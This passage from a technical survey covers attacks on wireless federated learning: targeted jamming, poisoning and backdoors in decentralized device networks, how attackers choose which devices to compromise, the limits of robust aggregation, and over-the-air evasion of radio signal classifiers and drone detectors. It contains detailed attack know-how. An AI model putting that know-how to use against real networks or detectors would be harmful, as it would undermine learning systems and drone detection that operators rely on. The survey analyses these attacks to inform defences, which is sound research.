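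Shuvo and colleagues show that jamming works on real equipment, but they report no comparison with jamming a device at random, so it is unclear how much the choice of target adds. They argue that identifying the type of network makes targeted jamming possible, but they jammed both types in the same way, and the attacker mainly needed to be able to follow a device.

### Networks without a server

If devices exchange models only with their neighbours, a jammer can cut the network into parts that no longer learn from each other. *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek, 2023) tests two ways of choosing which links to jam. One finds the minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose loss splits the network, and jams those first. The other jams links to devices with few neighbours, since losing a single link isolates a device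 with only one neighbour. The second method is much easier to compute and is nearly always as effective.

The task was again to tell BPSK from QPSK, and each device had 1,000 training samples. In one set of tests, the attacker could jam about a quarter of the links anywhere in the network (half in the line network), blocking both directions. In the other, it had two jammers with a limited range and could block the same number of one-way transmissions. The table gives the average accuracy over all devices, with the chosen targets picked by the simpler method.

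| Layout | No attack | Chosen links | Random links | Two jammers, chosen positions | Two jammers, random positions | Every link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 devices | 94.9% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 76.4% | 93.0% | 72.0% |
| Line, 5 devices | 88.2% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 88.2% | 70.1% |
| Star, 9 devices | 84.3% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 64.1% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| Ring, 16 devices | 84.1% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 63.7% |
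| Grid, 25 devices | 85.1% | 81.8% | 84.9% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 66.5% |

The two short-range jammers did more damage because they could stop a device from learning from others by blocking only what it receives, rather than both directions of a link. The same number of blocked transmissions can therefore affect more devices.

Jamming chosen links usually did much more harm than jamming random ones, but not in the line network. There the selection rule picks the two end links, which isolates the end devices but leaves the middle three connected. Random jamming left smaller groups and did more harm on average. The star network's figure for jamming every link is probably a copying error, because it matches the figure for jamming random links and is higher than the figure for jamming only a few.

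Average accuracy also hides large losses at individual devices. In the 20-device network, jamming the chosen links reduced the average by only 5 points, but accuracy at the worst-off device fell from 94.0% to 54.7%, barely better than guessing. Shi and colleagues tested every device on signals recorded at all the locations, but an isolated device learns only about its own location.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest simulating jamming by dropping a share of the network's messages or forcing timeouts in each round. If the drops are random, such a test resembles the random attacks in the table, which hardly reduced average accuracy in the 20-device network.

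### Jamming and poisoning together

Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 moving vehicles, 94 of which had data. The vehicles learned to recognise floods of malicious safety messages. Those that trained alone averaged 68.1% accuracy, and exchanging models with neighbours raised the average to 80.0%.

Jamming can remove at most that 12-point gain, because a vehicle that receives nothing can still train on its own data. Blocking reception at the ten vehicles with the most accurate models had almost no effect on average accuracy, which was 79.8%. It was 74.1% with 50 vehicles jammed and 69.1% with 90. An attacker wouldn't know which vehicles had the best models, but it could observe which ones were within range of many others. Jamming the 47 vehicles with the most neighbours reduced accuracy to 73.5%, about the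 same as jamming the 50 with the most accurate models.

Unlike jamming, poisoning can leave a vehicle less accurate than if it had trained alone, because the vehicle learns from false labels. When the attacker flipped every label on the same 47 vehicles, average accuracy fell to 64.1%. When the attacker also jammed them, accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.9%. Demir and colleagues explain that a jammed vehicle can no longer pass its misleading model to others. This fits their statement that jamming isolates a vehicle, but they also say that they cut only incoming connections, which would still let the vehicle send its model to others.

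Combining the attacks did much more harm in some tests that chose the two sets of targets separately. Flipping all labels on the 47 vehicles that did best when training alone gave 66.2%, and also jamming the 25 that did best with shared models lowered this to 48.4%. But poisoning 70 vehicles and jamming 25 gave 52.8%, so a larger attack did less harm. Demir and colleagues suggest that the larger group included vehicles whose models were already so poor that flipping their labels improved them. That may be part of the explanation, but the irregular pattern makes it hard to draw a general rule.

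The vehicles averaged their models without any robust aggregation. Against a robust rule, jamming could also help a poisoner by raising the proportion of harmful updates among those that arrive. If three of ten devices are compromised, the median's guarantee holds. If the attacker also jams the uplinks of four honest devices, three of the six updates that arrive are harmful, and the guarantee no longer applies. A server that aggregates whatever arrives should therefore assume that missing devices may be honest, and postpone the round if too many are missing.

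### Getting the update through

The simplest defence is to resend lost packets. If a jammer blocks half of all attempts at random, five attempts in a row fail only about 3% of the time, but if it transmits continuously, every attempt fails until it stops. The 5G experiment in effect tested this defence against a jammer that chose its targets. When the server waited for missing updates, it eventually received them and the model kept its accuracy, but jammed rounds took 5.5 to 7.6 times as long. If the jammer never stops, the server needs a deadline after which it continues without the missing update.

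Frequency hopping increases the power needed for continuous jamming. The device and the base station switch channels in a secret order, so the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. With 50 channels, only a fiftieth of the power falls on the channel in use, a reduction of 17 dB. There seem to be no published tests of frequency hopping for federated training. Hopping would help less if the attacker could learn the next channel. Shuvo and colleagues decoded scheduling records that contain the frequencies a device will use, and a jammer that read them quickly enough could follow the device.

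*R-SFLLM* (Djuhera, Andrei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework to resist jamming in split federated learning, where devices offload parts of a large language model to remote servers. Most other work on unreliable links does not model an attacker. For example, *Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses poor connections and heterogeneous data by choosing which devices take part.

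### Training with updates missing

A server can also fill the gap left by a missing update. In *FedAR* (2024), it reuses the last update it received from the device, with a weight that depends on how long the device has been silent. Storing an update for each of a million devices would take 4 terabytes of memory for a model with a million four-byte parameters. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) proposes FedAWE, which compensates for missed rounds with only a small, fixed amount of extra memory and computation. FedAWE allows for patterns of absence that change over time, as they do when devices move.

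But devices in such models drop out at random. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026), for instance, assumes that each device is available in each round with a certain probability, which can differ between devices and change from round to round. A jammer can keep that probability at zero for a chosen device. The server then has either no update from that device to reuse or one that becomes more outdated each round, and the device never returns to make up for the rounds it missed.

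*Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability* (Su, Xu and Yang, 2023) considers an attacker who chooses which devices to silence. In the journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, the attacker can change which ones as training proceeds. Simple variants of federated averaging and of a related method, FedProx, still converge, and the server doesn't need to know how many devices the attacker can silence. No method that relies on noisy gradients can converge faster. Experiments on synthetic and real data supported the analysis.

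Convergence doesn't mean that the model learns what the silenced devices know. Suppose the attacker silences a share $\epsilon$ of the devices, whose average update would have been $B$, while the others average $A$. The correct average is $(1-\epsilon)A + \epsilon B$, but the server receives only $A$, so its error is

$$\epsilon\,(A - B).$$

If all devices hold similar data, $A$ and $B$ are nearly equal and jamming does little harm. But in the earlier example, if the attacker always jams the one vehicle in ten that drives on snow, the server cannot learn about snow-covered roads. To fix this, the operator has to restore that vehicle's radio link or find another vehicle that drives on snow.

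## Attacks on training without a central server

In decentralized federated learning, a compromised device can send harmful models only to its neighbours, but those neighbours pass on part of the damage when they share their own models. The harm therefore depends on where the compromised devices are in the network as well as how many there are.

### How a poisoned model spreads

After training locally, device $i$ replaces its model $\theta_i$ with a weighted average:

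$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_j.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ form a table called the mixing matrix, $W$. A weight is zero if two devices aren't neighbours. A common choice is Metropolis weights, which give the link between devices with $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\max(d_i, d_j)}.$$

Each device keeps whatever weight is left for its own model. In a line of three devices, the centre has two neighbours and each end has one, so both links have weight 1/3. The ends keep 2/3 for themselves and the centre keeps 1/3:

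$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose each model is a single number, all three start at 0, and an attacker changes the value at one end to 9. After one round of averaging, the values are 6, 3 and 0. After two rounds, they are 5, 3 and 1. The attack has now changed the model at the far end, although that device never exchanged models with the attacker. In general, the entry of $W^t$ in row $i$ and column $k$ is the share of device $i$'s model after $t$ rounds that came from device $k$.

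Real devices also keep training on clean data, which weakens the poison as it spreads from device to device. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026), a backdoor in a simulated ring of devices survived only a limited number of hops from its source.

An attacker can also manipulate the weights, because neighbours have to tell each other how many neighbours they have. If the centre of the line were compromised and claimed to have only one neighbour, each end would give it a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

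### Which devices to compromise

In a ring of 20 devices, four compromised devices in a row have only two honest neighbours in total, and the furthest honest devices are eight hops from the nearest compromised one. If the attacker spaces the four evenly, the compromised devices have eight honest neighbours, and every honest device is within two hops of a compromised one.

Most tests of attacks and defences have placed the attackers at random or in fixed positions. An attacker who knows the network's structure could compromise its most central devices. Degree centrality counts a device's neighbours. Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest paths between other devices pass through a device. Eigenvector centrality is high for devices whose neighbours are themselves well connected. But the most central devices often sit close together, so they poison the same part of the network.

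*The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2023) proposed spreading the attackers out. Its method, MaxSpAN-FL, first gives every device a region by searching outwards from it, neighbour by neighbour. With 25 devices and five attackers, each region holds about five devices. The method then picks the first attacker at random and repeatedly adds the device whose region overlaps least with those of the attackers already chosen.

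MaxSpAN-FL, a method for choosing which devices to compromise, was tested on 25 devices that learned to classify images of clothing. The devices were placed at random in a square and linked only to nearby devices, as in a network of short-range radios. Five compromised devices trained on perturbed images, as in Wang, Sahay and Brinton's attack on signal classifiers. When all devices had the same data distribution, the honest devices' final accuracy was 19.6% under MaxSpAN-FL, 22.3% under random placement and 34.8% when the attacker chose by eigenvector centrality, so choosing central devices was much worse for the attacker than choosing at random. With heterogeneous data, or with links between random pairs of devices regardless of distance, MaxSpAN-FL and the best alternative were within one percentage point of each other.

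*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, adds a step that sometimes moves an attacker to its most central neighbour. It also tests networks with hubs, in which new devices are more likely to link to well-connected ones. In these networks, placing attackers by eigenvector centrality did the most damage, with a final accuracy of 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for the new method and 21.1% for random placement.

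In a 25-device network with two attackers, the new method had its largest reported advantage over the next best placement, 679%, measured by the accuracy lost over the whole attack. A ratio that large probably means the other placements did very little damage.

Piaseczny and colleagues also offer a proof that eigenvector centrality is not the best guide for an attacker. But the proof assumes that every device has the same number of neighbours, which gives every device the same eigenvector centrality, so it can't explain the experiments, where centrality differed between devices.

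The placement of attackers matters less when the network changes afterward. In one test, devices and links failed at random after the attackers were placed. As failure rates increased from 10% to 30% for devices and from 2% to 20% for links, final accuracy in the short-range network rose from 21.9% to 27.6% under the new placement method. In the network with hubs, random placement gave the lowest final accuracy in three of the four failure settings.

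### Byzantine Placement Influence

Testing every possible placement is impractical. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five devices from 50, and measuring the harm from just one means training the network with and without the attack, several times over. Gabrielli and Tolomei replace the training with a score calculated from the mixing matrix, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI). If $B$ is the set of compromised devices, $H$ the set of honest ones and $T$ the number of rounds, the score is

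$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\ \sum_{k \in B}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}.$$

This is the total weight that an average honest device gives to the attackers' models over $T$ rounds, including models that reach it through other devices. It sums over $t$ because the attackers send newly poisoned models every round.

In the three-device line, if the centre is compromised, each end gives it a weight of 1/3, so the score after one round is 1/3. If one end is compromised, the centre gives it 1/3 and the far end gives it nothing, so the average is 1/6. For the second round, the score needs

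$$W^2 = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre again gains 1/3, for a total of 2/3. The compromised end gains the average of 3/9 and 1/9, which is 2/9, for a total of 7/18.

The centre's lead matters less as training goes on. Although it grows from 1/6 to 5/18, it never exceeds 1/2, while both scores keep rising by about 1/3 per round. Position therefore matters most when training is short, the network is large, or the poison fades before it has spread.

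The formula also explains why centrality and distance each work on some networks. With Metropolis weights, every row and column of $W$ adds up to 1, so each compromised device contributes a total weight of exactly 1 per round to the network. Some of it goes to compromised devices, including itself, and does the attacker no good. With $m$ attackers among $n$ devices, the score equals

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{n-m}\left(mT - \sum_{i \in B}\ \sum_{k \in B}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}\right).$$

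An attacker can increase its influence only by wasting less of it. It wastes less by compromising devices that have more neighbours than the devices around them, since these keep little weight for themselves. It also helps if the compromised devices are far from one another. Choosing devices by their number of neighbours pursues the first aim, while MaxSpAN-FL spreads them apart.

The score measures exposure rather than the number of honest devices harmed, so exposing one device twice counts the same as exposing two devices once. The score also leaves out local training, and it assumes that the attacker knows every link and that the links don't change. These assumptions are plausible for fixed sensors or base stations, but much less so for moving vehicles.

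### Six kinds of network

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the placements on networks of 50 devices, five of them compromised, that trained for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits. All devices had identically distributed data and averaged models without any defence. The stronger of two BPI methods chooses the attackers one at a time, each time adding the device that raises the score most. It then swaps one chosen device at a time for an unchosen one until no swap raises the score.

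In the backdoor test, each compromised device put a small white square on 20% of its images and labelled them 0. The table shows the average attack success rate on honest devices.

| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Eigenvector centrality | MaxSpAN-FL | BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of five in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 26.9% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Ten groups of five, more links between groups | 41.4% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
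| A few hubs with many links | 19.7% | 49.6% | 39.2% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Five loose communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0% | 50.4% | 46.6% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby devices | 32.3% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

BPI averages about 54% over the six networks, compared with 44% for choosing the devices with the most neighbours and 29% for random placement. Its advantage over random placement is clear on the last four networks. Its advantage over counting neighbours is less certain, because each figure averages only five runs. For the five communities, the 95% margins of error are about 9 points for BPI and 13 for counting neighbours, as large as the gap between the two methods.

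In a second attack, intended to cause general damage, every compromised device added a vector in the same random direction to its model in each round. The vector was 64 times as long as the initial model. BPI placement lowered accuracy by 20.5 to 21.3 points, depending on the network, and random placement lowered it by 13.1 to 19.8 points. Even a crude limit on length would block such a large change, so this result applies only to networks without a defence.

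### Why robust rules struggle without a server

A server can compare all the updates in a round, but a device in a ring receives only its two neighbours' models. Taking the median of these doesn't protect the device, because the median of two values is their average, which one compromised neighbour can shift to any value.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several rules on 20 devices, four of them compromised, using handwritten digit data that differed strongly between devices. They measured the highest error rate among the honest devices. Each device had ten neighbours in most tests, but the last two columns of the table show results for devices connected in a ring.

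| Rule | No attack | Attack on the trimmed mean | Dissensus attack | Ring, no attack | Ring, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 91% | 91% | 10% | 90% |
| Median | 14% | 63% | 87% | 10% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 81% | 86% | 19% | 90% |
| ClippedGossip | 10% | 91% | 91% | 11% | 11% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Random noise raised the median's error rate to only 15% with ten neighbours, but to 90% in the ring, which is no better than guessing. Devices that trained alone had an error rate of up to 29%, so under many of these attacks a device would have been more accurate if it had ignored its neighbours.

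The attackers' positions mattered here too. In three random networks, 16%, 22% and 32% of all links connected a compromised device to an honest one, and the trimmed-mean attack raised the median's error rate to 41%, 62% and 88% respectively.

### ClippedGossip

ClippedGossip and BALANCE both give each device a reference that the attacker can't replace directly, namely the device's own model. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, limit how far each neighbour can pull a device away from its own model $x_i$:

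$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl(x_i + \text{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\bigr).$$

The clip function shortens any difference longer than $\tau_i$ to length $\tau_i$. Suppose a device holds 1.0, its four neighbours send 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and −20, every weight is 1/5 and $\tau_i$ is 0.5. The function clips the last neighbour's difference from −21 to −0.5, and the device's new value is 0.96. This method is centred clipping with the device's own model as the centre.

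The guarantee depends on the weight that attackers have, not on their number. If $\delta$ is the largest share of weight that any honest device gives to compromised neighbours, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest devices' gradients differ, the final error is roughly

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the honest devices would agree by averaging alone. It is 1 if every honest device has a link to every other and 0 if the honest devices are split into groups with no links between them. For three honest devices in a line it is 1/3, so the error can be nine times as large as in a fully connected network. The guarantee also requires $\delta$ to be small compared with $s^2$.

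He et al. prove that any method can fail when the network is poorly connected. Suppose a single honest link joins two large groups of devices, A and B, and one attacker also has a link to each group. Every device holds 0 or 1, and the devices want to find the average. All of A holds 0. In the first case, B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to be the gateway to another group like B in which every device holds 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the attacker's imaginary group holds 0. The devices in A receive the same messages in both cases, but the correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Whatever average they settle on is therefore off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

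The attacker in this proof has to invent a group of devices, which it couldn't do if every device had a verified identity that all the others knew. He and colleagues consider such identities impractical on general networks, and point out that methods based on digital signatures need far more communication. Verified identities might be easier to provide for a vehicle maker or network operator that already issues certificates.

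Robust rules can also stop honest groups from learning from each other. In a test with no attackers, one group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, with one link between them. The geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only about 50% accuracy because they discarded the only model that arrived from the other group. ClippedGossip limited that model's influence instead of discarding it, and did about as well as plain averaging.

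Adding one random link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which cuts the error term in the formula by a factor of about 3.4. He and colleagues recommend adding such links. In a radio network, that may require longer range or a relay.

The dissensus attack uses averaging to cancel the influence of a device's honest neighbours. If those neighbours would raise a parameter by 0.3, the attacker sends the device a value that lowers it by 0.3. Under plain averaging, the device then learns nothing from its neighbours, much as if a jammer had cut it off. The attacker can send a different value to each of its own neighbours, which may have no direct link over which to compare what they received.

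ClippedGossip's poor results in the table may not reflect the original method. Fang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as limiting a received model's length to that of the device's own model. The original method, by He and colleagues, limits the distance between the two models, and *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) also describes it this way. If only length were limited, an attacker could send a device its own model with every sign reversed, and the device would accept it unchanged.

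### BALANCE

BALANCE, the method that Fang, Zhang and colleagues propose, rejects distant models instead of shortening them. In round $t$ of $T$, device $i$ accepts a neighbour's model $w_j$ only if

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert w_i \rVert.$$

The device then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own model, which gets half the weight by default. With the default $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the largest accepted distance shrinks from 30% of the length of the device's own model to 11% by the end of training, as honest models become more alike.

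With BALANCE, a device doesn't need to know how many of its neighbours are compromised, and a majority of compromised neighbours can't outvote it. The method withstood an attack designed against it even when 80% of devices were compromised. When each device had a 20% chance of dropping out of any round, the method's worst error rate was still at most 12% under all the attacks tested.

The convergence proof adds little to these results. With the default settings and the learning rate used for the digits, its upper bound on the average squared gradient norm is at least 2,000 times the product of the largest possible gradient norm and the largest possible model norm. But the proof already assumes a bound on the gradient norm, and it improves on the square of that bound only if the largest possible gradient norm is more than 2,000 times the largest possible model norm.

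### Moving the attackers

Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated two of the BALANCE tests with the same networks and number of attackers, but used BPI to choose which four devices to compromise. The backdoor's average attack success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. BALANCE sometimes left honest devices with a stronger backdoor than plain averaging did, perhaps because it rejected some honest models, giving the poisoned ones more weight.

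These figures come from a much weaker version of BALANCE. Gabrielli and Tolomei set $\gamma$ to 1.5 and $\kappa$ to 0.5, so the largest accepted distance started at 150% of the model's length and ended at 91%. An all-zero model is 100% away, so it would have passed for the first 81% of training. Each device also gave its own model a quarter of the weight instead of half.

With the default settings, Fang, Zhang and colleagues had found a success rate of only 1% on both networks, even for the worst-off device. But their attackers multiplied their models by 20, which makes a backdoor easy to reject. Gabrielli and Tolomei's attackers only poisoned their data, so their models stayed closer to the honest ones. Nobody seems to have tested the default settings against well-placed attackers who only poison their data. Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiment still shows that a fixed placement can make a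 defence look far stronger than it is, since only the attackers' positions changed between its low and high figures.

### Backdoors in a network of vehicles

Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, tested backdoors on the 94 simulated vehicles from the related jamming study. The task was again to recognise floods of malicious safety messages. The attacker changed the reported position in some training messages to (0, 0) and relabelled malicious messages as benign. A malicious message reporting that position could then pass as harmless.

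When one vehicle trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data gave the attack a 94% success rate. When the vehicles shared models, the attack's average success rate across the network was only about 20% with ten vehicles compromised, and reached 90% only with 70 compromised. Demir, Erpek and colleagues conclude that sharing models makes the network substantially more resilient.

The comparison sets the harm to one compromised vehicle against the average harm to all vehicles, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose all 94 vehicles trained alone and behaved like the one tested, which misclassified 94% of triggered messages when poisoned and 1.5% when not. The attack's average success rate would be about 11% with ten vehicles compromised and about 70% with 70 compromised. Both figures are lower than those with shared models, so sharing seems to have spread the backdoor to vehicles that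 the attacker never touched. Sharing may still have protected the compromised vehicles themselves by diluting their poisoned models, but the averages can't show this.

Demir, Erpek and colleagues also flipped labels without a trigger. They chose the vehicles by number of neighbours, by the size of the connected group around them, or by how much of the time they had any connection. When every malicious message on 25 vehicles was relabelled, the network missed 54% to 56% of malicious messages across the three methods. With 70 vehicles, it missed 84% to 86%. Position may matter less when vehicles keep moving, though the study didn't compare these methods with random placement.

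The two defences in the study remove suspicious examples from the vehicles' training data. One removes messages that are labelled benign but resemble malicious ones. At the setting used for retraining, it caught 78% of the poisoned examples but also flagged 27% of the genuine benign ones. The other removes messages with unusual positions, and improved the detection of malicious messages under the backdoor attack by an average of 38.8%. Both can help an honest vehicle that has picked up bad data, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software can switch the filter off.

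### Does removing the server help?

Demir, Erpek and colleagues list resilience to failures and better defences among the benefits of removing the server, but their experiments compare shared training only with vehicles that train alone. They don't test the same attacks on a network with a server.

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) argues that removing the server adds risk, mainly to privacy. Every device receives its neighbours' individual models, whereas when there is a server, secure aggregation can hide these models even from it. This is a strong objection to training without a server on phones or medical devices, but it doesn't show whether poisoning becomes easier.

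For plain averaging, the BPI formula suggests that removing the server doesn't help attackers. With a server and equal weights, attackers contribute a share $m/n$ of every device's model in each round, wherever they are. Without a server, Metropolis weights limit the average exposure over $T$ rounds to what $T+1$ rounds with a server would give. Well-placed attackers get about that much, and poorly placed ones get much less. In the three-device line, the compromised centre scores 2/3 after two rounds, the same as with a server.

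Harmful updates are harder to defend against without a central server. A server that receives 20 updates, four of them harmful, can limit the damage by taking the median. If the same devices form a ring, each has only two neighbours. Some honest devices must then have a compromised neighbour, and the median does not protect them. Attackers can also send different updates to different neighbours. He and colleagues calculate that the trusted server "can be removed without significant slowdowns", but they assume that every device is linked to every other. With 50 devices, that requires 1,225 links, which few radio networks could support.

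Removing the server rules out attacks by a dishonest server and lets training continue if a base station fails. If an operator has a trustworthy server within reach, these benefits probably don't outweigh the loss of a single place to compare all the updates. Vehicles or sensors out of range of any base station must train without a server, and the most promising defence tested so far for them is for each device to check the updates it receives against its own model.

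## Evasion of the trained model over a wireless channel

An evasion attack begins after training ends, so robust aggregation and checks on updates don't prevent it. Federated training makes evasion easier because an attacker who controls one device can train honestly, keep a copy of the model, and use it to calculate perturbations offline, where no server can observe them. Kairouz and colleagues conclude in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion.

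Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured a participant's advantage over an outsider with 40 devices. They attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps instead of one, recalculates the gradient after each step, and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the size limit. With ten steps, a participant reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from 93% to zero, while an outsider who had to train a substitute model reduced it to 2%. The gap was larger on photos of faces, where the participant reduced accuracy to zero and the outsider to 13%, and on news articles, where the figures were zero and 25%. The real advantage may be larger still, because the outsider's substitute came from the same training method with a different random seed, and a real outsider would rarely have such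 good data.

### Perturbing the receiver's input directly

Early work on radio signals assumed that the attacker could add a perturbation directly to the classifier's input. In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a network that recognises 11 modulation types. For each wrong type, their algorithm finds the gradient direction towards it and searches for the smallest step in that direction that changes the classification. It then uses the step that needs the least power. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB), the network misclassified every signal at all three noise levels tested. Accuracy also fell considerably when the perturbation was ten or more times weaker than the noise.

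An attacker who tailors a perturbation to each signal has to know that signal in advance. A universal perturbation is a single waveform that fools the classifier on most signals, so the attacker can prepare it once and transmit it repeatedly. Sadeghi and Larsson calculated the gradient direction for each signal in a recorded set and took the first principal component, the direction these gradients have most in common. With a tenth of the signal's power, this waveform halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of equal power reduced it much less. At an SNR of 10 dB, that power corresponds to a PNR of 0 dB, at which perturbations tailored to each signal reduced accuracy to zero.

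The universal waveform was almost as effective when shifted in time, so the attacker doesn't need to synchronise with the transmitter. It also worked almost as well when calculated on a different network. But it was added at the receiver's input, without a radio channel in between.

### Sending the perturbation through the air

A channel weakens and rotates each sample of the perturbation before it arrives. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues model the received signal as

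$$r = H_t x + H_a \delta + n,$$

where $x$ is the legitimate signal, $\delta$ the perturbation, $n$ the noise, and $H_t$ and $H_a$ hold the channel coefficients from the transmitter and the attacker. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the receiver, the best perturbation of power $P$ under the usual linear approximation is

$$\delta = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{H_a^* g}{\lVert H_a^* g\rVert_2}.$$

The asterisk stands for the complex conjugate, which cancels each sample's phase rotation in advance. The formula also puts more power into the samples that will arrive strongly.

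The attacker could instead divide by the channel, so that the perturbation arrives with exactly the intended shape. Suppose a signal has two samples, $g = (1, 1)$, the channel gains are 1 and 0.1, and $P = 1$. Dividing by the channel gives about (0.10, 0.995), which puts nearly all the attacker's power into the second sample, where the channel is weak. This perturbation arrives as (0.10, 0.10) and raises the loss by 0.2. The formula above gives (0.995, 0.10), which arrives as (0.995, 0.01) and raises the loss by 1.0.

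The simulations used Sadeghi and Larsson's classifier at an SNR of 10 dB. Perturbations designed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect at low PNRs. Those designed with the conjugate formula were the most effective at most PNRs, while those designed by dividing by the channel worked poorly.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues then tested attackers with less knowledge and found that knowing the channel helped more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knew the channel exactly but had only 40 earlier recordings instead of the current signal still did better than one who knew both and divided the perturbation by the channel. An attacker who knew only the channel's statistics could simulate many possible channels and look for a perturbation that suited most of them, but this attack was much weaker.

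How closely the attacker's substitute model matched the target also mattered more over the air. A perturbation calculated on a substitute with the same architecture worked about as well as one based on the channel's statistics. When the substitute had one extra layer, the attack was about as weak as one that ignored the channel. A compromised device in a federated network doesn't need a substitute because it has the real model.

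An attacker who has the model must still account for each device's channel to fool them all at once. A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver. To fool both with one transmission, the attacker had to add the gradients for both receivers, each adjusted for that receiver's channel.

These simulations probably exaggerate the channel's importance because they give each of the 128 samples its own fading coefficient. At a million samples per second, 128 samples last about an eighth of a millisecond, and the channel between slow-moving devices hardly changes in that time. If all the samples shared one coefficient, dividing by the channel and multiplying by its conjugate would produce the same waveform. An attacker who ignored the channel would then be wrong only about one phase angle and the overall strength.

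### Tests with real radios

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev et al., 2025) describes attacks on detectors that turn radio recordings into spectrograms, images of signal strength by time and frequency, and look for the patterns of known drones. The attacker wants to hide one type of drone while the detector continues to recognise the others.

Gazit and colleagues optimised a universal waveform lasting about half a millisecond, with a tenth of the drone signal's power. They shifted it randomly in time during optimisation so that a separate transmitter could play it in a loop without synchronising with the drone. The table shows results for one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom. The first five columns give average precision (1 is perfect) in tests that added the waveform to recordings. The last column gives the share of signals missed when the waveform travelled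 through the air.

| Detector | No attack | Equal-power noise | Attacker has the model | Attacker has substitutes of all five types | Attacker has no substitute of this type | Missed over the air at 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 100% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 100% |
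| Faster R-CNN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 87.5% |

Random noise of equal power had no effect, while an attacker with access to the model hid the drone almost completely. None of these detectors were trained with federated learning, but the difference between the third column and the fourth and fifth indicates what a compromised participant would gain.

The over-the-air tests used the waveform calculated on substitutes of all five types. It raised the share of the drone's signals that the detectors missed from at most 10% at each of the three distances tested to at least 87%, except for YOLOv9 at 3 m, which missed 71.5%. The detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals.

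The attack appears stronger over the air than on the recordings, possibly because the two tests used different measures. The recordings were scored by average precision, which includes detections at every confidence level, whereas the over-the-air test counted any detection with a confidence below 0.4 as a miss. The attack waveform may have worked without knowledge of the channel because spectrograms record signal strength but not phase.

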